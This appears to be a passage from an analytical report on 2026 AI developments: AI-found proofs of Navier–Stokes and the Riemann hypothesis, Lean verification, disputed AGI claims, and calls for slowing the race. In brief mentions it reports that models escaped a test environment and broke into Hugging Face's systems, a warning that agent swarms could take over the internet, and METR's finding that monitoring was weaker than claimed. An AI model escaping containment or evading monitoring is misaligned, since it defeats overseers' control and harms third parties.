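Human mathematicians also mistook a solved problem for an open one that autumn. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. While preparing their paper, they discovered that another mathematician had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question.

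Weil's claim was false, but AI was helping to produce original results within months. By January 2026, people working with AI had proved previously open Erdős problems, according to the history on Lean's website. An OpenAI model later solved a problem that Erdős had posed in 1946, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On 26 June Alexeev, by then an OpenAI employee, announced that he had guided ChatGPT in producing a complete Lean version of a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture.

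### Navier–Stokes, 8 September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a blow-up, or singularity, where the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and specialists took about three years to conclude that it was complete.

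On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that the company had described a proof without publishing it. OpenAI soon posted a paper and a Lean version of the proof. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, considered the Lean code the most important part because anyone could check it by machine.

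OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents reached their proof. OpenAI gave groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It told some Navier–Stokes groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

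Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison estimated that the text the agents generated would have cost a customer $15 million at Astra's public prices, and Live Science reported that the company gave the same figure.

The theorem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording permits this, so the result answers the prize question, though OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money.

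Four weeks later, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two differ in places. At one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean version needs five and uses a different calculation. The mathematicians argue that the Lean check confirms the theorem, but that readers still have to check the written argument in the ordinary way. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

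### The dispute over credit

Just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge released three related results. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster described the project as a private collaboration. The most important result showed that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they extended a method that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

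Buckmaster published a statement the same night. He said OpenAI researchers told him on 6 September that their model had received only the problem statement. During the calls, he said, he learned that a whole team had been guiding it. He had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and said he got no answer when he asked whether the new model had been trained on them. He also said OpenAI proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

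OpenAI gives a different account, saying that it offered a joint release and recognised the pair's priority on the result for the Euler equations with a force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked at user data to solve the problem. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that "we did not use their prompt or models or proof", according to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

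Buckmaster saw OpenAI's use of an outside force as a warning sign, because hardly anyone else was trying that route, and Howlett reports that the two teams' methods were similar. This is weak evidence of a leak, since the official problem allows a force in exactly the versions that ask for a breakdown, and OpenAI had assigned those versions to some of its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the Spanish pair's published papers. OpenAI's training data records could settle whether there was a leak, but outsiders cannot see them.

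### Whether rivalry changed the timing

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler result | |
| 22 August | Lean confirms it | |
| 28 August | | Starts training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears that two Millennium problems have fallen and starts work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician | |
| 5 September | | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
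| 6 September | Learn of OpenAI's proof | Finishes the Lean check and contacts Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Release their results | |
| 8 September | | Announces its result |

OpenAI says that the rumours and a sudden improvement in its own model prompted its effort. The proof came on a Saturday, 88 hours after OpenAI first launched its agents, so the launch must have come within about a day of the rumours reaching the company on Tuesday. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's first prompt came after word of his work had reached the company. The two sides dispute almost everything else, which makes their agreement on this point more credible.

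The rumour was wrong. The pair had solved an Euler problem, which is not one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and had an unfinished proof for an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself until it finished its own proof. Nobody had made the claim publicly, but the rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars within a week.

The pair had also meant to spend weeks making the AI-written proofs readable, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they brought their release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster called one of the resulting papers "AI slop". Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had discussed the proof with Buckmaster by phone, also wrote that the pair had to release it far earlier than planned.

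Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably still have tried its new model on famous problems, perhaps some weeks later. Rivalry affected the timing and scale of the effort more than the result. It also led OpenAI to run thousands of copies of a model still in training. The company says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but no outsider has published a check of that statement.

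### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge's proof came with no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

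The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted on his blog nine days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean? Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it forgets to exclude zero. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had examined.
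2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two separate programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Could the proof exploit a fault in Lean itself? Several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These answers come from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and finished them on the same day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and he confirmed that too.

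Understanding the Riemann proof will take far longer. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of several AI models, but it still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. The others included Buckmaster and Alpöge's proofs of blow-up for both Euler and Navier–Stokes with no outside force, a harder result than OpenAI's.

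Torres reports that on the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. A specialist had been reading the draft for months, but readers using AI models reported problems in it about eight hours after it appeared.

Lean does not make every claim quick to settle. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 whose Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The company retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A month after the release nobody had systematically run the four tests on the collection, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. The Riemann proof, by contrast, had dozens of volunteers and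 a statement that specialists had agreed on years before. A claim of AGI would also attract plenty of volunteers, but they would have no agreed statement to test.

### Why some claims settle faster than others

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The names of the problems | About a day |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The complete Lean proof | One day |
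| Llama 4's second place on LMArena | The weights | Six days |
| Reflection 70B's test scores | The weights, then a hosted version | Two days for serious doubts, four weeks for an explanation |
| o3's FrontierMath score | A different version, four months later | None for the original model |
| OpenAI's account of its training data in the Navier–Stokes case | The company's word | None |

A formal proof contains all the evidence for the theorem, so the program that checks it doesn't take into account who wrote it, how much help they had or whether they are honest. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about twenty years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Producing a formal proof used to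 be the slow part of checking but is now fast.

Published weights are weaker evidence because, although anyone can run an open model, its score depends on the wording of the questions, the computing time for each answer, the test harness and the scoring program. When a result falls short of the advertised one, the company can blame the tester's set-up, as Shumer did. Testers need days or weeks to try enough set-ups to rule that out. They also can't tell from the weights how a company made the model, which is why DeepSeek's training cost stayed in dispute.

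A company that keeps its model in-house controls all the evidence, and by the time outsiders get access, it may have replaced the version that produced the result. OpenAI had been training its Navier–Stokes model for less than two weeks when it announced the proof, and training was still going on.

Some claims in an announcement can also be easier to check than others. Anybody could run the Lean proof of OpenAI's theorem, but there was no similar way to check the company's statements about how much human guidance the agents had, what the model had trained on and which safeguards were in place. An AGI claim would consist almost entirely of statements that can't be checked this way.

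### Letting outsiders in

Two companies have begun to let outsiders examine unreleased models from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

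In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

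Under these arrangements, a narrow redaction may hide a training method without changing the verdict, but a delay can make even a correct verdict useless. OpenAI took only about a day to react to a rumour, so an assessor's report published two months later would come too late to affect such a reaction. It would help if the companies agreed in advance that assessors could say immediately whether a public claim matched what they had seen, and publish their reasons later. Neither company has announced such a rule. The agreements also cover only two companies, and those companies chose their assessors.

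### Perplexity as a common measure

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Such limits need a measure that rivals can compare, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

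perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/128, and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

Perplexity is useful as a common measure because it doesn't require agreement about what intelligence is, and companies already track it during training. It also changes smoothly, whereas test scores bunch up near 100% once models become good enough. On 22 November OpenAI had published its own record, measured on its internal code. METR calculated from those figures that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

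Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

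The Navier–Stokes case supports the first objection, because OpenAI's result depended on thousands of agents sharing ideas, which a measure of how well one model predicts text does not capture. A company could also game the measure by training on text resembling the test passage, or by reporting figures for a smaller model than its best. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping the test text secret and running the models itself, which would require access like METR's at Anthropic. Companies would also have to compare scores per character, because they divide text into tokens differently.

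Even a reliable figure for how well a model predicts text would not settle an AGI claim, but it could expose some bad ones. If a company announced a huge advance and an outside body found that its model predicted text no better than last year's, rivals would have a reason to wait before reacting. They would have less reason to wait if the company attributed the advance to a new way of using the same model.

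### When accurate news speeds up a race

In some models of races, close contests are more dangerous when rivals know where they stand, so better checking could increase the danger. OpenAI's loss figures could have that effect, because a rival that believed them would conclude that progress had sped up sharply and that it had less time than it thought. No laboratory has publicly changed its plans because of the figures, but they came out only two weeks ago.

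A race over Navier–Stokes developed even though Buckmaster and Alpöge had published nothing. In the absence of a paper, a rumour credited them with more than they had done. In an email on 3 September, Buckmaster said there was confusion about which problem they had solved, but he did not say which one it was. The OpenAI mathematician replied that details would be useful "to avoid competing here". If he had learned that the pair had only an Euler result, OpenAI might have felt less urgency, but it might also have learned exactly what to work on, which was presumably what the pair feared.

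A published perplexity score would show rivals both how strong a model is and whether its maker is keeping to a limit, and the race models treat these two kinds of information differently. Laboratories could instead give their scores to an outside body that announced only whether each laboratory was within the limit, much as confidential warnings cut the risk of acceleration in Ding's model. The public would have to trust that body, and a company could still leave the scheme if it found the limit inconvenient.

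## The AGI claims of September 2026 and the reaction to them

Five days before OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof with machine-checkable code, the company's president made a much larger claim that nobody could verify.

### Two announcements

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, to a limited set of organisations, and said paying customers would get it within days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

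He hedged in other ways too. He said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he had once predicted. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI if one wanted to. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he gave the answer quoted earlier, that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called it "almost this blurry thing".

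Over the holiday weekend that followed, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had an obvious interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), so both statements are ambiguous claims. They also contradicted what other OpenAI executives had just said. Huxiu's Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) lists three answers that OpenAI executives gave within ten days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was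 not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way, and Brockman said AGI had arrived.

### A claim people had heard before

By September 2026 researchers and executives had been announcing AGI, or hinting at it, for more than three years.

| Date | Who | Claim | Test offered |
|---|---|---|---|
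| March 2023 | Microsoft researchers | "Sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 | Informal trials on many kinds of task |
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford | Leading language models were already AGI | None; they argued from the range of the models' abilities |
| December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI engineer | OpenAI had already achieved AGI | "Better than most humans at most tasks", with no measurements |
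| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knew how to build AGI | None |
| April 2025 | The economist Tyler Cowen | OpenAI's o3 was AGI | His own questions to the model |
| February 2026 | Four academics at the University of California, San Diego | Current models had human-level general intelligence | Replies to common objections |
| March 2026 | Huang | AGI had been achieved | An interviewer's suggestion: an AI that could build a billion-dollar company |

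Brockman was more cautious than several of these people. He said in spring 2026 that he expected AGI "within the next couple years", in a remark that Versolexis reproduces. On 2 September, the day before the launch, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that Altman had told customers Astra would invent new things, which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

Huang had therefore announced AGI twice in six months. Rivals learn little from a claim that people make this often and this loosely. Altman seems to agree, since he recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

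### What Astra could do

The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model into small abstract games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan its moves. Before launching the test, the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

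With its best memory set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more trial and error than people, even on games it could solve. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports those results, calls them a major milestone, and says the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra the best model the foundation had tested.

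Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had early access to Astra and reported that it could do complex, meaningful work for him over several days. Huxiu quotes him but warns that almost all the impressive examples came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI.

OpenAI's own results were uneven. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The lower scores are weak evidence against AGI, because many people would also do badly on such tests. Astra's unreliability on long tasks is a better objection. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

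Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if testers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks nobody can say Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to measure it against. Unlike Walsh's objection, hers can't be tested until people agree on what to measure.

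The AGI Society tried to get round this by setting Astra against many of the tests proposed over the decades. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. For the imitation game, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tried Astra on several of the other tests. The coffee test also requires a body, which OpenAI's definition of AGI does not.

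The society included ten tasks that the psychologist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet about AI's progress by the end of 2027. A system that managed eight of them would be strong evidence of general ability. One task is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra did for Navier–Stokes. Others, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, could be disputed by judges for years. The list is still the nearest thing to an agreed test, because Marcus, a well-known sceptic, and Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, both accepted it before anyone knew the results. Marcus cited it in his reply to Huang.

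The society also distinguished Astra from the stronger, unreleased model that found the Navier–Stokes proof. A company can make its case for AGI look stronger by listing the achievements of several systems together when no single system can do them all.

Huxiu's essay goes further and argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would dispute real AGI. That doesn't follow, since much of the European press doubted the Wright brothers for years after they first flew.

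### One model, two scores

The most quoted score from the launch was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 62.7% when ARC Prize changed the harness, the software that gives a model its task and can keep its notes between steps.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter instead uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

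| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on the model's reasoning setting with the standard harness, but barely with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points more with reasoning set to "none" and its memory intact than at maximum effort with only its own notes. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

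News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the standard harness, and that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still an eightfold rise in two months. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, concluded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

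Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter stores the model's reasoning and gives it back, but it doesn't solve the games. She also writes that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9%, although Brockman put at least as much weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer.

Which score is fairer depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the whole product. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman treated it as a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. On that view, testing Astra without its memory features is like making a person forget every thought they did not write down. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to remember. A common interface is also the only way to compare companies. ARC Prize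 now publishes both scores.

Constantin recounts that Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. The hallucination rate listed for Astra, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A competitor's listed FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78%.

### Why replication did not settle it

The scores themselves were never much in doubt. ARC Prize ran the tests, published both scores on launch day and made its testing software public. *Fortune* clarified its launch story the next day to say which harness had produced which score. Within three days, reporters had explained the difference between the two scores.

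Other companies reached scores similar to Astra's headline result within ten weeks. ARC Prize's results page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. GPT-6.2, OpenAI's next major model, scored 100% on 17 November.

None of this settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. A failed replication would have been just as inconclusive, because even if Astra had scored only 62.7%, Brockman could still have pointed to its work on a computer.

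OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", so a test of paid work would have been the most relevant evidence. OpenAI has built such a benchmark, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch left it out. The charter's wording is too vague for any score to have been decisive, but this one would have been evidence of whether the model met OpenAI's own definition, which a puzzle score or a mathematical proof cannot provide.

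### The contract that once gave the word a cost

Microsoft used to have a financial reason to challenge a declaration of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to Willison. The phrase implied that the deal would not cover later technologies. The companies never published the contract's definition of AGI.

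The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI specified what an AGI declaration would change. In April 2026, both companies announced that they had replaced those terms with fixed dates.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
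| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the expert panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusivity, at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so a genuine breakthrough would have benefited it in other ways. But Microsoft had a financial reason to contest a false declaration, and a panel would have had to rule on it.

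The panel might not have satisfied scientists. If the reported threshold of $100 billion in profits still applied, it would have judged how much OpenAI's systems could earn, and a puzzle score would hardly have mattered. But an outside body would have had to see the evidence, and its verdict would have had consequences. OpenAI would also have had a reason to choose its words carefully, and Brockman could speak so loosely on 3 September partly because his words had no such consequences.

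Removing the clause had the advantage of taking away OpenAI's financial motive to declare AGI too early. The remaining motive was good publicity, which is much easier to seek, so in the race models' terms, declaring AGI had become cheap talk.

There is little sign that the companies dropped the clause because they expected an AGI claim. Directions on Microsoft (2026) connects the new terms to a dispute over cloud computing. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted it might challenge the cloud deal that came with the investment.

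### Rival companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra. The updates could not have been responses to Brockman, because ARC Prize dates Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, and companies prepare a model for months before releasing it.

A faster pace afterwards would be better evidence of escalation. ARC Prize's results page lists eight entries for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in the 79 days up to 2 September and nine in the next 79, which is no real change. The count excludes models that companies kept in-house, and it cannot show whether anyone shortened a safety test.

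In public, the heads of these companies called for slowing down. On 6 September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects these statements.

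On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) in the *New York Times*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree.

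Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown for reasons that had little to do with the word AGI. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Altman had also changed his position before the launch, telling Axios on 2 September that progress on safety would set the pace of OpenAI's releases "from here on".

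OpenAI had delayed Astra in August to add safety testing, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported on 8 October that safety concerns had led the company to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by 17 November, less than eleven weeks after it claimed the AGI era had begun. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was describing an industry split over whether to coordinate a slowdown. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told people to watch the lobbyists as well as the executives, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

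These companies may still have been racing. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going until the others do, which is the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model. But the evidence suggests that these companies saw no need to speed up just because a competitor had used the word AGI. Google and Anthropic had strong models of their own and could judge Astra by using it.

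### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The US government had examined Astra before its release. Under an executive order from June, companies can voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad launch. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Brockman told reporters that officials had asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) observed that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because the release did not need the officials' approval. When Forlini asked how the review worked, Brockman declined to explain.

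The review could also have helped officials decide whether the model was a threat, since they had probably seen it for themselves by launch day and did not have to rely on a press briefing. Eisenhower was in a similar position during the missile gap, when he learned more from spy-plane photographs than from Khrushchev's boasts. Nothing public shows whether the agencies used their access for that purpose.

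On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the calls to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. In ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he adds that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. He had been saying much the same since the summer, and *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the view on 24 June. He was also answering people who wanted a pause for safety reasons, so his remarks alone don't show that the government was escalating in response to the AGI claim five days earlier.

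AGI came up in Congress a week later. On 15 September Bessent told lawmakers that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of closed American ones, and that the United States needed more open-source AI in response. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also mentioned a step towards AGI. He was referring to Anthropic's Mythos, not to Astra or Brockman's announcement, and Anthropic had not claimed to have AGI.

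Bessent's tone towards China softened within days. On 16 September he said the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month and agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safety rules because he wanted to keep America's lead. On 25 September he announced that he would appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", without explaining what the force would do (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*). The announcement might count as escalation, but Trump was also playing down AI's risks, and he did not present the force as a reply to any company's claim.

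By November the US and Chinese governments had a formal dialogue on AI. Bessent said on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keep a direct channel open for emergencies. He hoped that this would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that neither side promised to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that the Trump administration prefers the word "superintelligence" to describe the technology.

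Such a channel between governments could matter a great deal if a company made a more alarming claim, because one government could ask the other what had happened before acting. It would work less well for an AGI claim than for an accident, because a government may not know what its own companies have built and would have reasons to lie if it did.

Beijing's view of the September claims is harder to trace. Its clearest recorded response was to join the alert system and the dialogue. The Huxiu essay shows that at least some Chinese commentators were sceptical of the announcement. Its author concluded that AGI had gone from a name to a promise, then a contract clause and finally a slogan.

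The European Union had new powers when Astra appeared, but a claim of AGI does not trigger them. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate an AI model after its release if the company's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. It can then demand access to the model through the company's API or to the source code. From 11 September, makers of digital products had to report actively exploited security flaws within 24 hours. The EU had set both dates in laws passed well before Astra.

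### Reacting to the word or to the model

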